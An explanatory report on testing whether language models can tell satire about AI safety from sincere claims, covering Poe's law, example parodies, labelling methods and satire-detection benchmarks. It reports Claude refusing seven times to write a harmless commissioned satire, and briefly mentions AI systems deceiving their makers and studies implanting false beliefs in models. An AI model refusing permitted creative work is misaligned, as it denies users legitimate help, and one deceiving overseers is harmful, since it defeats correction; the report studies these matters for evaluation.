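# Can language models tell satire about AI safety apart from sincere claims?

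## What counts as satire about AI safety, and what a model has to get right

Satire about AI safety ridicules the people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence, their critics, or the companies that build AI systems, by saying things its author does not mean literally. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, process both this satire and serious work on the subject, which often appear on the same websites and use the same vocabulary. A model that confuses the two can repeat a joke as fact or treat a serious warning as a joke.

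Sincere claims about AI safety can sound like satire. The satirical website of the Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers, an invented organisation, opens with the question *Who aligns the aligners?* and complains that researchers cannot agree whether a hostile superintelligence will "destroy humanity, or just enslave and torture us forever". The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter and more capable than humans. The book is sincere, but a sympathetic *Book Review* still had to assure its readers that Yudkowsky and Soares are "not kidding" and mean the title "very literally".

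The two statements differ in whether the author asserts them, and most of the evidence for that lies outside the sentence. Their content doesn't distinguish them. If anything, the sincere one is more extreme, since the parody allows for survivors. The parody site also has a countdown to its next prediction of when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky, on the other hand, has been warning about AI for twenty years, according to *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas page by Ethics Unwrapped. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him explaining that someone "just has to say what's actually happening".

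### Satire, parody, hoax and sincere claim

Parody is satire that imitates the form of its target. Examples include a fake research centre and a mock press release such as *ACME Alignment Co announces aligning humans*, in which a company gives up on fitting AI to human values and decides to fit humans to the AI's values instead. A sincere claim is a statement its author intends as true, however strange it sounds. Sincerity does not depend on truth, so Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would be sincere even if it were entirely wrong, and a parody can contain accurate statements.

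A hoax is a false statement that its author wants people to believe, at least for a while. Hoaxes overlap with satire, because many April Fools' jokes work as hoaxes until the reader notices. *Is Satire Dangerous in the AI-Age?* (2025), a post on a computer science blog, describes a borderline case. The blogger had made up a title for Pope Leo XIV's undergraduate mathematics thesis, expecting readers to see that it was false. One commenter objected that it would have to be funnier to count as satire, and the blogger agreed. A made-up thesis title that ridicules nobody is closer to a hoax. For a language model, though, the danger is much the same, since either way an otherwise reliable web page contains a false statement.

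Some texts mix jokes with sincere claims, so neither "satire" nor "sincere" is a correct label for the whole text. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a post from April 1, 2022, "ostensibly" an April Fools' joke, which announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post opens by saying that humanity is not going to solve the alignment problem, and its author has since defended a very similar view in earnest.

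### Poe's law

This problem is an instance of Poe's law, the observation that without a clear signal of the author's intent, some readers will mistake a parody of an extreme view for a sincere expression of it. The law comes from a 2005 argument about creationism on a Christian internet forum. One user remarked that without the winking smiley in another user's comment, people might have thought it was serious. Nathan Poe replied that without a smiley or some other blatant display of humour, someone will mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. Jerry Schwarz had given a similar warning in 1983 to users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, telling them that people would take unmarked satire seriously no matter how obvious it seemed to its author.

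In *Poe's Law, Group Polarization, and the Epistemology of Online Religious Discourse*, the philosopher Aikin (2009) states Poe's law more strongly, claiming that online parodies of religious extremism are roughly indistinguishable from sincere extremism. Aikin argues that the law applies beyond religion because online discussion has become polarised, and that people who keep invoking it may deepen the polarisation. The weaker version, which is about signals, is more useful for testing a language model because a tester can remove the signal and see whether errors go up.

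Authors often leave the signal out on purpose. LessWrong, a forum where people discuss a lot of alignment research, asks users on its *April Fool's* tag page not to add the tag to posts on the day itself, to avoid spoiling the surprise. The blogger who invented the Pope's thesis described the same dilemma, since labelling a joke makes it less fun. In other cases the signal is there but easy to lose. *Introducing Deepgeek*, a spoof product announcement written mostly by the language model DeepSeek R1, ends with a note wishing readers a happy April 1st, which is lost if someone copies only the body of the post. A directory of civic technology projects lists the *Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers* using the centre's own description of itself.

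Readers can also mistake sincere work for satire, an error that Poe's law doesn't cover. *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* (2021) counts at least 72 joke papers that scientists have posted to the preprint server arXiv on or around April 1. It adds that some papers posted at the start of April each year look so ridiculous that many people may take them for jokes, though their authors may be serious. It gives no examples. For serious papers posted then, the date is misleading, though it is normally a good clue.

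### Why sincere claims about AI safety sound like jokes

AI safety research asks how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines alignment, one part of this research, as the challenge of making sure that AI systems "reliably pursue human values and interests". It defines scalable oversight, a related area, as methods for controlling and evaluating AI systems as they grow more capable than humans. Sincere predictions about what might happen if this work fails can be harder to tell apart from satire. Some researchers expect AI systems to deceive their makers by appearing to be under control when they are not. Some think that humanity could die out. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave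 a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

A parody researcher who gives humanity a fifty-fifty chance and then goes back to work is giving an estimate well within the range of real survey answers. The same holds for parodies of the sceptics. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!", while another thought that the biggest risk was people ruling out catastrophe as impossible. Each might well see the other's position as a caricature.

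This makes plausibility a poor guide, but some evidence suggests that models use it anyway. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that judged videos by their content alone and flagged a real construction accident as fake, on the grounds that the injury was "highly improbable". This is a single case from a different field, but a model that judged AI safety claims by their plausibility would dismiss many sincere ones.

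### Three ways a text reaches a model

A satirical text can reach a model through training, retrieval or the prompt. In training, the developer adjusts the model's internal parameters using an enormous body of text, and a joke in that text may affect later answers without any record of where it came from. In retrieval, the system fetches web pages when the user asks a question and answers from them. The prompt is whatever the user gives the model directly, such as a pasted article with a request to summarise it.

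Each route leaves the model with different clues. With a pasted article, it has the full wording but often not the date or the website. With retrieval, it may have all of these plus the other search results, but it may not use them. Marcus recounts in *April fools bring May hallucinations* how Google's AI repeated an April Fools' joke about a nonexistent mathematics problem, even though every result about this supposedly important problem was a few days old and came from one social network. With training, the model probably retains the surrounding clues only weakly by the time anyone asks.

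It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a model learned a joke in training or retrieved it while answering. After the blog post about the Pope, a reader asked Gemini whether Leo XIV had studied Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics, and Gemini presented a thesis title on that subject as fact. Leo became pope on May 8, 2025, and the blogger described the incident on May 18. Developers do not usually retrain a model that quickly, so Gemini probably retrieved the joke, but this is an inference from the dates.

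How a model is given a false claim also affects how readily it drops the claim when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims in several ways, including stating them in the prompt and synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that treat the claims as true. Both methods got the model to use the claims in related tasks. When the researchers challenged it, the model tended to drop claims it had only from the prompt but often kept those it was trained on, except for ones that contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

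The gap may not be permanent. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents for many different facts, each document starting with its fact inside a special tag. The aim was for the model to treat any fact in that tag as one it had learned in training. The results came close to those of synthetic document finetuning on some measures and fell short on others.

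### Three abilities

"Does the model understand the satire?" runs together three things that a tester needs to measure separately:

- labelling a text correctly as satire or as sincere;
- not repeating the content of satire as fact;
- describing correctly what people in the field believe.

A model can correctly label a claim as false and still use it. One of the claims that Slocum and colleagues trained into a model was that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). The model could pick out the false law when asked to find what was wrong with a text that stated it, but it used the same law to solve physics problems. The claim was not satire, but a model could similarly explain that a text is a parody and still draw on it when a question does not mention the source.

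A model can also avoid a false answer without spotting the joke. For *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) turned articles from satirical sites such as The Onion and its French counterpart Le Gorafi into straight-faced questions. One asked which country was planning to send elite units to secure French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. A bad answer described a confidential agreement with Italy. A model that replied that it knew of no such plan would pass, even if it did not recognize that the question came from satire. The result depends on the instructions as well as on what a model knows. When the instructions asked for short answers, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%.

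A model can also score well on spotting satire by labelling nearly everything as satire. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tested models on Romanian sentences that switch between languages. Without worked examples, Google's Gemma 3 27B labelled only 1.2% of the satirical sentences as sincere, but it also labelled 92.0% of the sincere sentences as satire. A model with that habit would rarely mistake a parody of alignment research for sincere research, but it would be useless for finding out what alignment researchers think.

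A model can misdescribe the field even when no satire is involved. Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Any one of these answers is a respectable position, but together they are far more uniform than the researchers' answers, and Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. However, Kauk asked the models for their own estimates, not for a description of expert opinion, so the result only suggests how well they would describe it.

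### Whether anyone has tested this directly

As of December 2026, no published study appears to test language models on satire about AI safety itself. The closest match in subject is a joke, *An unexplained annual spike in false claims on the EA Forum* (Häberli, 2026), about a forum of the effective altruism movement where AI safety is a regular topic. Häberli claims to have built a classifier for misleading posts there and to have found a surge of falsehoods every April 1. The statistics are part of the joke. A podcast version is dated April 2, so a system that relied on the date to recognise an April Fools' post would miss it.

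Researchers have mostly tested models on satire of general news. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) uses 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical paper. Results like these show which mistakes models can make, but the error rates may not carry over to AI safety. One reason is that a model that recognises an article as coming from The Onion can usually tell from the source alone that it is satire. Recognising the source helps less with posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum, which publish jokes alongside serious research, sometimes by the same people.

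## Choosing the test texts: parody, sincere claims and texts that mix them

Testing a language model on satire about AI safety requires building a test set with parodies from more than one side, since a model might recognise mockery of alignment researchers but miss mockery of their critics. The set also needs sincere texts, preferably from the same websites and dates as the parodies. Without sincere texts, a model could score well by calling everything a joke, as Gemma 3 27B nearly did with the Romanian sentences.

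For each text, the tester records what the author meant and the evidence for it. Finding that evidence takes most of the effort, because satirists tend not to say that they are writing satire.

### A parody of the field

The Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers is a good first item because a news outlet has reported on it. According to The Verge's *Aligning those who align AI, one satirical website at a time*, Louis Barclay founded the site with someone who wished to remain anonymous. The site was up by September 13, 2025, when Alec Muffett recommended it on a blog, so its date doesn't suggest a joke the way April 1 would.

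The centre claims to be merging every other AI centre into "one final AI center singularity". It recruits only from the San Francisco Bay Area, and applicants must "believe AGI will annihilate all humans in the next six months" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans in every area). Anyone who comments on its LinkedIn announcement becomes a fellow. Visitors can also generate their own AI centre, with an executive director, in under a minute.

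The site's real criticism is less clear. Kendra Albert, a machine learning researcher and technology lawyer, told The Verge that it mocks people who have drifted from present harms, such as biased models, energy use and lost jobs, to "very, very theoretical" risks of an AI takeover. The Verge itself described the target as the tangled ties between AI safety groups and AI companies. The home page displays the logos of about thirty of these centres, which suggests the simpler criticism that there are too many of them. Barclay did not clarify the criticism, and told the reporter in character that the website was "the most important thing that anyone will read about AI" in this millennium or the next. An answer key should accept all three readings and mark them as interpretations.

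A model that receives only the words of the page misses the most obvious giveaways. The swirling lines in the background spell out "bullshit" after about thirty seconds, and one job advert eventually leads to Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", the song of a long-running internet prank. The model does receive the claim on *Who aligns the aligners?* that 250,000 AI agents and 3 humans read the newsletter. It also receives a notice saying that the centre is completely unaffiliated with the organisations whose logos it shows, which is presumably true, and that the logos are there because a design agency thought they would look good.

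Albert, who knows the field, at first thought the site was real. The tester can use his mistake as a rough human baseline, because a model that makes the same mistake on a quick look is doing no worse than an informed reader.

The tester can turn this one parody into several items by removing clues:

- the full text of the site, with the job adverts;
- the opening of the home page alone;
- the centre's entry in the civic technology directory.

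Muffett's post, *Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers*, could also be used as a test text. It calls the site "a wonderful and absolutely necessary tool for AI policy experts". Muffett was presumably joining in the joke, but a model shown the recommendation without the site would have little reason to think so.

### A parody of the field's critics

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) claims to prove that no machine will ever be larger than a human. It gives seven arguments and calls each sufficient on its own. Replacing size with intelligence turns the arguments into familiar objections to the idea of superintelligence. The paper does not name the people it mocks, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

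| Argument about size | Objection to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Nobody understands how the human body grows large, so nobody can build a larger machine. | Nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence, so nobody can build a more intelligent machine. |
| "Human-level largeness" is meaningless, because height, volume and weight are different measures. | Intelligence is not a single quantity, so "human-level" and "superhuman" have no clear meaning. |
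| Humans are already universally large, since they can stand on chairs or put on thick sweaters. | Humans can in principle understand anything, with enough tools and cooperation, so nothing could be fundamentally smarter. |
| Evolution taught people to fear large beings, so the fear is irrational. | Fear of superintelligence comes from evolved worries about dominant rivals and not from evidence. |
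| A machine and a human together are always larger than the machine alone. | Teams of humans and machines will always outperform machines alone. |
| A machine might take up space, but it could never be "larger than life". | A machine might act intelligently, but it would lack consciousness or real understanding. |
| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rule out large machines. | Human thought relies on quantum effects, or on insights that Gödel's theorem puts beyond any computer. |

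Some of the parody's targets are easy to recognise. One is the argument from Gödel and quantum mechanics, whose best-known defender is the physicist Roger Penrose. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic has some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Garfinkel and colleagues add two equations from quantum stochastic calculus, then say that the remaining details are too dense for a general audience. Their remark about "alpha males" in Silicon Valley seems to echo the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has described fears of AI takeover as a projection of alpha-male psychology. In a footnote, they concede that some existing systems exceed human size "in narrow dimensions" and give lamp posts as an example, which mocks people who dismiss each superhuman system as merely narrow.

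The joke is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a line of reasoning by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Cranes and cargo ships are larger than people, so any form of argument that would prove they can't exist must be flawed. The reductio works better against some objections than others. A cargo ship beats a human on height, volume and weight, so it hardly matters which measure people choose. The two sides dispute whether an AI could beat humans on every measure of intelligence, and a critic could reasonably reply that the analogy fails there. The parody shows that the objections, as stated, don't prove superintelligence impossible, but it leaves open whether superintelligence is possible.

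A model can misread the paper in two ways. It can take the paper literally, as being about the size of machines, an error that users can easily notice. Or it can work out that size stands for intelligence but miss the irony, and report that Garfinkel and colleagues consider superintelligence impossible. The second mistake is more harmful because the summary sounds informed and attributes to nine real researchers the opposite of their view.

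Reversing the paper's conclusion doesn't give the right answer either, because something can be possible without being imminent. The best clue to the authors' view is their last footnote. They observe, as if it were odd, that many academics who worry about supersized machines accept that such machines are unlikely to arrive soon. They add that these academics merely believe in preparing for distant or improbable events, a position that has also led people to "similarly provocative stances" on climate change, pandemics and seatbelts. Read without the irony, the footnote makes a modest claim that unlikely dangers can still deserve preparation. The label for this text should therefore record that the authors reject the seven arguments as proofs of impossibility and appear to favour preparing, but it should not attribute a forecast to them.

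The paper shows signs of both parody and sincerity. It is dated April 1, 2017, and its references include an Urban Dictionary entry on "living large" and a Facebook message. But its authors are real people with affiliations such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, so a model that judged the paper by their credentials would trust it. Many of the references are also to real scientific work.

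### Jokes by insiders

People who work on alignment also make fun of themselves, and their jokes assume a lot of background knowledge. In *ACME Alignment Co announces aligning humans*, the company's founder, Juff Rocherson, left a firm called ClosedTechni over worries that it was building models too quickly. Readers who know that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic will see that ClosedTechni refers to OpenAI, while everyone else will see an unfamiliar company with a plausible history. A tester can check how much a model depends on the silly names to recognize the parody by replacing them with ordinary ones and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

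*Introducing Deepgeek* announces a model that keeps warning its users of humanity's doom. Its training data supposedly consisted of 42 exabytes of LessWrong comments, papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and transcripts of interviews with Yudkowsky. The post gives its "epistemic status", a note where forum authors usually state their confidence, as "Freaked out". It describes the true alignment problem as preventing users from feeling "even briefly optimistic about technology". The post mocks the field's gloomy tone, but people who agree often tease each other this way, so the mockery doesn't show that the author thinks the risks are imaginary.

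Sometimes an author later explains, out of character, how a text was meant, so the tester doesn't need to guess. In *Behind Open Asteroid Impact*, Linch looks back on an April Fools' website for a spoof company with the same initials as OpenAI, calls it a joke, and names people in AI and AI safety as the main audience.

A text is harder to label when a language model wrote it. In June 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers*, a sequel to the supersized machines paper. It is a 23,000-word essay on why no machine will ever solve a Rubik's Cube as well as a human. The label depends on what the author means, and it is unclear what Claude meant, if anything. In practice, the label can be based on what the person who commissioned and published the text meant. Gwern calls the essay satirical in the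 subtitle and in a closing note, and explains in the published prompt which arguments it was supposed to ridicule.

Claude at first refused to write the satirical essay about Rubik's Cubes. It replied that it was "not comfortable creating content that could potentially mislead people" about serious topics, even as satire, and six more attempts also failed. The refusal is a genuine output, though a reader could mistake it for a parody of a cautious chatbot. Claude wrote the essay after Gwern gave it a starting list of criticisms that GPT-4o had produced.

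That list could mislead anyone compiling a test set, because GPT-4o attached a real person's name to each criticism, and the names are not evidence of what those people believe. For example, it credits Alan Turing with the objection that the halting problem limits how well a machine can solve the cube. The halting problem is Turing's, but in a 1950 paper he argued against using such mathematical limits to show that machines can't think. A model that learned from the page could pick up false attributions even if it understood that the essay was a joke.

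Famous parodies may be in a model's training data, together with discussions that explain them, so a correct label may reflect memory more than understanding. Gwern found that the models available in 2023 and 2024 had not learned the 2017 paper very well, but newer ones might have. Testers can avoid the problem by using Gwern's method to generate an unpublished parody. To get a long, coherent one, Gwern told the model to list the fallacies by category, then write a title, an abstract and a table of contents, and only then write the sections one at a time. A person still has to check that the parody ridicules its intended target.

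### A mixed text: "Death With Dignity"

Each statement in Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post of April 1, 2022 needs its own label. The best evidence for these labels is a comment by one of his colleagues at MIRI, who reported that both Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed the comment. As far as the colleague knew, the only jokes were the title and the answer to question 6 in the post's Q&A. The title was a joke because neither pessimism nor a way of thinking about it is a strategy. In the answer to question 6, Yudkowsky half pretends that the whole post is an April Fools' joke. The colleague described the rest as an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views in his usual colloquial style.

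| Statement in the post | Label | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI announces a new "Death With Dignity" strategy (the title). | Joke | The endorsed comment names it as one. |
| Humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan. | Sincere | Yudkowsky has made the same claim on other dates. |
| Doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". | Sincere but not literal | The colleague gives "0% probability" as an example of loose wording. |
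| The unit of dignity is the log odds of survival. | Sincere | It is not among the two jokes, though some readers were unsure. |
| People should try to help humanity die with more dignity. | Sincere | The colleague calls it an honest suggestion to people who share the pessimism. |
| A few projects will help a little, "and then we all die". | Sincere | It is not among the two jokes, though one reader wondered. |
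| The post is a preview of what might need saying later, if things get desperate (the answer to question 6). | Joke | The colleague denies that the post is any such preview. |

The line about log odds shows how a statement can be funny and serious at once. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds almost exactly one bit, although both figures round to 0%. Raising it from 50% to about 67% also adds one bit. "From 0% to 0%" is a joke about rounding, but log odds do let people with tiny chances see their progress.

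One reader objected that maximising the expected log odds of survival can mean turning down a gamble that improves humanity's overall chances. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1% chance of survival and a 50% chance of leaving it with a 1% chance. The overall chance of survival is then 0.55%, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But the average of the log odds corresponds to a survival chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising expected log odds would turn the gamble down. Someone replied that log odds were a guide for the short term and that the overall probability was the long-term goal. People don't usually argue like this about something they think is a joke, so both probably took the measure seriously.

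Question 6 can mislead any procedure that relies on what a text says about itself. Its confession that the text is a joke is itself one of the jokes, and a model that takes it literally may wrongly conclude that Yudkowsky was only joking about doom.

The title also causes trouble, because a joke can be partly true. The colleague listed several claims that readers might take from the title and marked each one true or false. It was true that much of MIRI's research leadership thought humanity's chances of survival were very low, but false that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk.

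Readers disagreed about the post at the time. One complained that the answer to question 6 cleared nothing up, and suspected that the date gave Yudkowsky plausible deniability for extreme claims with little support, but later thanked the colleague for the explanation. Another took a long time to decide whether the post expressed Yudkowsky's real thoughts or ones he might have in some probable future. A third apparently took the title literally and asked, "completely seriously", how people could help now that MIRI had changed its strategy.

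*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, sorts the post in nearly the same way as the endorsed comment. It says "MIRI announces" may have been a joke, but treats most of the rest as serious because Yudkowsky had said basically all of it on days other than April 1. It mainly objects to the slogan, because "dying with dignity" suggests a patient who has accepted death. It prefers "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for planning around the few draws that could still win the game. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* leaves out the jokes and presents the proposal as an answer to a psychological problem: people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance.

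Annotators have to distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement. A reader who finds the slogan depressing, or thinks the odds are much better than Yudkowsky does, is disputing a sincere claim, and annotators shouldn't label the claim a joke for that reason.

### Sincere claims that sound like jokes

The best sincere items are those that most closely resemble the satirical ones. "Death with dignity" has a nearly perfect match in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021. Asked which research directions people should prioritise, Yudkowsky said he didn't know and saw no way out through hard work alone. The remaining hope was a "miracle", meaning a pleasant surprise that he hadn't foreseen, and preparing for one probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The author and the phrase are the same as in the April post, but the discussion wasn't published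 on April Fools' Day and contains no joke. A model that labels it satire is probably reacting to the phrase or to the fame of the later post.

The comments under the April post provide another pair. One reader brought up an existing proposal to produce more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection, while trying to delay AI until they are old enough to work on the problem. The replies suggest that this was sincere, though it sounds like a parody of the forum. Other readers answered with details about American law and workplace fertility benefits, and one was already building a website to process genetic data. In another comment, someone wished for "a market in dignity certificates" to generate dignity in a distributed way, which is almost certainly a joke, although nobody explained it. Because both ideas are odd and come from the same web page, neither the source nor a general sense of what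 is reasonable separates them, but other people's responses do.

### How to assign the labels

The tester should look first for the author's own testimony, given out of character. Linch's account and Gwern's closing note meet this condition, but Barclay's interview and question 6 do not. A statement is more trustworthy if the author made it on another day, in another place, or in reply to someone who sincerely wanted to know. The next best evidence is a colleague's testimony that the author has endorsed. If there is none, the tester can check, as in the card-game reply, whether the author has said the same thing in other contexts. Dates, absurd references and other clues inside the text come last. If the label rests on them alone, the tester should record that, partly because the model under test will be using the same clues.

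A single label for the whole text is enough when every part is part of the same pretence, as in the supersized machines paper. Each statement needs its own label when the author means some parts and not others. Separate labels are also useful for pure parodies if the tester later wants to know which claims a model has repeated, because repeating some of them, such as the alignment centre's notice that it is unaffiliated, is not a mistake.

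For each statement, the tester can record:

- whether the author asserts it, does not assert it, or has left it unclear;
- whether it is true, as a separate question;
- whom or what it ridicules, if anyone;
- what the author actually thinks about the subject, where this is known;
- the evidence for the label, and which of it the model will be able to see.

Two or more people should label the statements independently, and at least one of them should know the field well. It helps to have them label the statements twice, first seeing only what the model will see, then with the author's testimony as well. The second round gives the correct labels, while the first gives a human baseline and shows which items are hard even for people. If informed readers split evenly on a passage from the April post, a model's wrong answer there is much weaker evidence of a problem than a wrong answer about lamp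 posts.

Raw agreement between annotators can make their labels seem more reliable than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 statements as sincere or not and agree on 90. If each calls 80% of the statements sincere, they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A low kappa might mean that the instructions are unclear or that the texts are ambiguous. To tell which, the tester needs to keep each annotator's label and a short reason for it, not only the majority verdict.

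Some disagreements will remain after the second round, usually because the author never explained the joke. Muffett's recommendation might be one of these cases. The tester should label such items "unclear", attach the annotators' votes and keep them in the set, but leave them out of the main accuracy score. The best answer a model can give for these items is to say that it isn't sure and give the reasons on each side.

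## Testing whether a model recognises satire it is reading

The most direct test is to give a model a text and ask whether the author means it. The model may label a sincere text as satire (a false positive) or a satirical text as sincere (a false negative). Testers need to measure both rates, since nearly all of the mistakes made by a model such as Gemma 3 27B can be of one kind.

### What the first satire detectors learned

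Researchers built satire detectors long before chatbots. In 2009, Clint Burfoot and Timothy Baldwin trained a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, to pick out satirical news by features such as slang and absurdity. Victoria Rubin and colleagues used the same kind of classifier in 2016. Its F-score was about 0.87, according to *WISE* (Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury, 2026). The F-score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision, the share of flagged texts that are satire, and *R* is recall, the share of satirical texts that the detector flags.

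Many detectors learned from articles that researchers had labelled by publisher, with everything from The Onion counted as satire and everything from The New York Times as real news. A detector can do well on such data just by recognising The Onion. To test for this, McHardy, Adel and Klinger collected almost 330,000 German articles from 4 regular news sites and 11 satirical ones for *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* (2019). They trained a neural network to detect satire, then trained a second component to guess the publisher from the same internal features. In an adversarial version, they also trained the network to favour features that made the publisher hard to guess.

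The clearest evidence comes from one sentence in an article from Der Postillon, a German satirical site. The article began with "dpo", a play on the name of the news agency dpa. The ordinary detector attended to that word, which appears only in Der Postillon. The adversarial detector attended to the phrase "series of murders" instead.

Overall, the ordinary detector's features identified the right publisher only slightly more often than always guessing the largest newspaper would have (55.7% against 53.9%). The gap was wider on the F-score for publishers (49.3 against 37.8), so the detector had picked up some publisher traits. But adversarial training removed most of that advantage and barely changed the F-score for satire (66.5 to 66.0), so the detector evidently didn't need those traits. McHardy and colleagues split the articles at random, so the same publishers appeared in training and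 testing, and the experiment couldn't show how well either version would work on a new publisher.

They suspected a related flaw in an earlier English dataset. Its satirical test articles came from sites that were not in the training data, but its regular test articles came from the same few sites as the regular training articles. A detector could therefore learn to recognise the regular sites and call everything else satire. A chatbot could make a similar mistake with AI safety by trusting the blogs of well-known labs and mistaking an unfamiliar research group's work for satire.

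A model can also score highly because it was given an easier task. Chhetri and colleagues found that MiniLM, a small language model, could separate satire from fake news in Reddit post titles with 87.6% accuracy. Neither group contained sincere, accurate posts, so we can infer little from the result about how often such a model would mistake a real warning for a joke.

### A benchmark of single sentences

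The most detailed recent results come from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*. The benchmark starts from *SeLeRoSa* (Smădu, Iuga and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 13,873 sentences from satirical and regular Romanian news sites. People labelled each sentence, which avoids the problem of labelling by publisher. Generic tags replace the names of people, places and organisations, so a model can't succeed by knowing which politicians satirists like to mock.

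The researchers then mixed English, German, French or Italian into the Romanian in four ways:

- translating half of the words at random;
- translating key phrases;
- translating a grammatical unit, such as a clause;
- asking Gemma 3 27B to mix the languages as a bilingual speaker would.

This produced more than 600,000 sentences. The prompt told each model that it was an expert in detecting satire and irony, and asked it to answer "satire" or "factual", with no option to say it was unsure. In the zero-shot condition, the model answered without worked examples. In the chain-of-thought condition, it first wrote out its reasoning in up to 50 words. The researchers also fine-tuned the open models by training them further on labelled sentences from the dataset.

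The table gives the results for five of the models on the mixed sentences. Macro-F1 is the average of the F-scores for the two labels. The last column is the share of satirical sentences that the model labelled satire minus the share of sincere sentences that it labelled satire. A model that guessed at random would score about zero in that column, however often it chose that label.

| Model and condition | Macro-F1 | False positives | False negatives | Difference (points) |
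|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | 69.5 | 27.8% | 32.6% | 39.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | 67.0 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, zero-shot | 56.0 | 64.5% | 11.7% | 23.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 61.9 | 52.2% | 17.3% | 30.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, zero-shot | 68.1 | 40.6% | 19.1% | 40.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, chain-of-thought | 66.5 | 44.9% | 16.9% | 38.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 77.5 | 22.2% | 21.7% | 56.1 |
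| Gemma 3 27B, zero-shot | 37.0 | 92.0% | 1.2% | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chain-of-thought | 41.3 | 87.0% | 2.6% | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 75.4 | 26.1% | 21.5% | 52.4 |

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5 mini have nearly the same value in the last column, which means they were about equally good at telling satirical sentences from sincere ones. They differed mainly in how readily they answered "satire". Luna missed about one satirical sentence in ten but called almost half of the sincere ones satire, while GPT-5 mini missed a third of the satire but mislabelled far fewer sincere sentences. How readily a model answers "satire" might change with the wording of the prompt, so testers shouldn't treat either error rate as a fixed property of the model.

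Mixing languages explains little of this. On the original Romanian sentences, Luna had 46.6% false positives and 10.0% false negatives, and GPT-5 mini had 28.2% and 28.0%. The mixing affected older models more. Gemma 3 27B called 76.3% of the sincere sentences satire in the original Romanian, and 97.9% when random words were in another language.

Writing out the reasoning helped some of the weaker models but slightly hurt Gemma 4 31B and badly hurt RoLlama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama adapted to Romanian. In one run on the plain Romanian sentences, RoLlama called 1,343 of 2,072 satire without reasoning and 1,665 with it. One sentence it got wrong expressed excitement about the many possible uses of a revolutionary invention, and in its reasoning RoLlama associated such optimism with satire. It also found irony in "Prompt, as always!", a sincere remark. A model that makes such mistakes would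 have trouble with writing about AI safety, where sincere authors promise that AI will cure every disease or warn that it will kill everyone.

Fine-tuning helped most, but the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, so some of the gain may come from learning how that dataset was labelled. Larger models did not clearly do better. On 391 hand-checked mixed sentences, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 and GPT-5 scored 61.1, against 61.8 for Gemma 4 31B. But those sentences are variants of only 50 originals, too few for the ranking to mean much. The originals also seem unusually hard, since GPT-5 mini scored 60.1 on them before any mixing, compared with 71.3 on all the plain Romanian test sentences.

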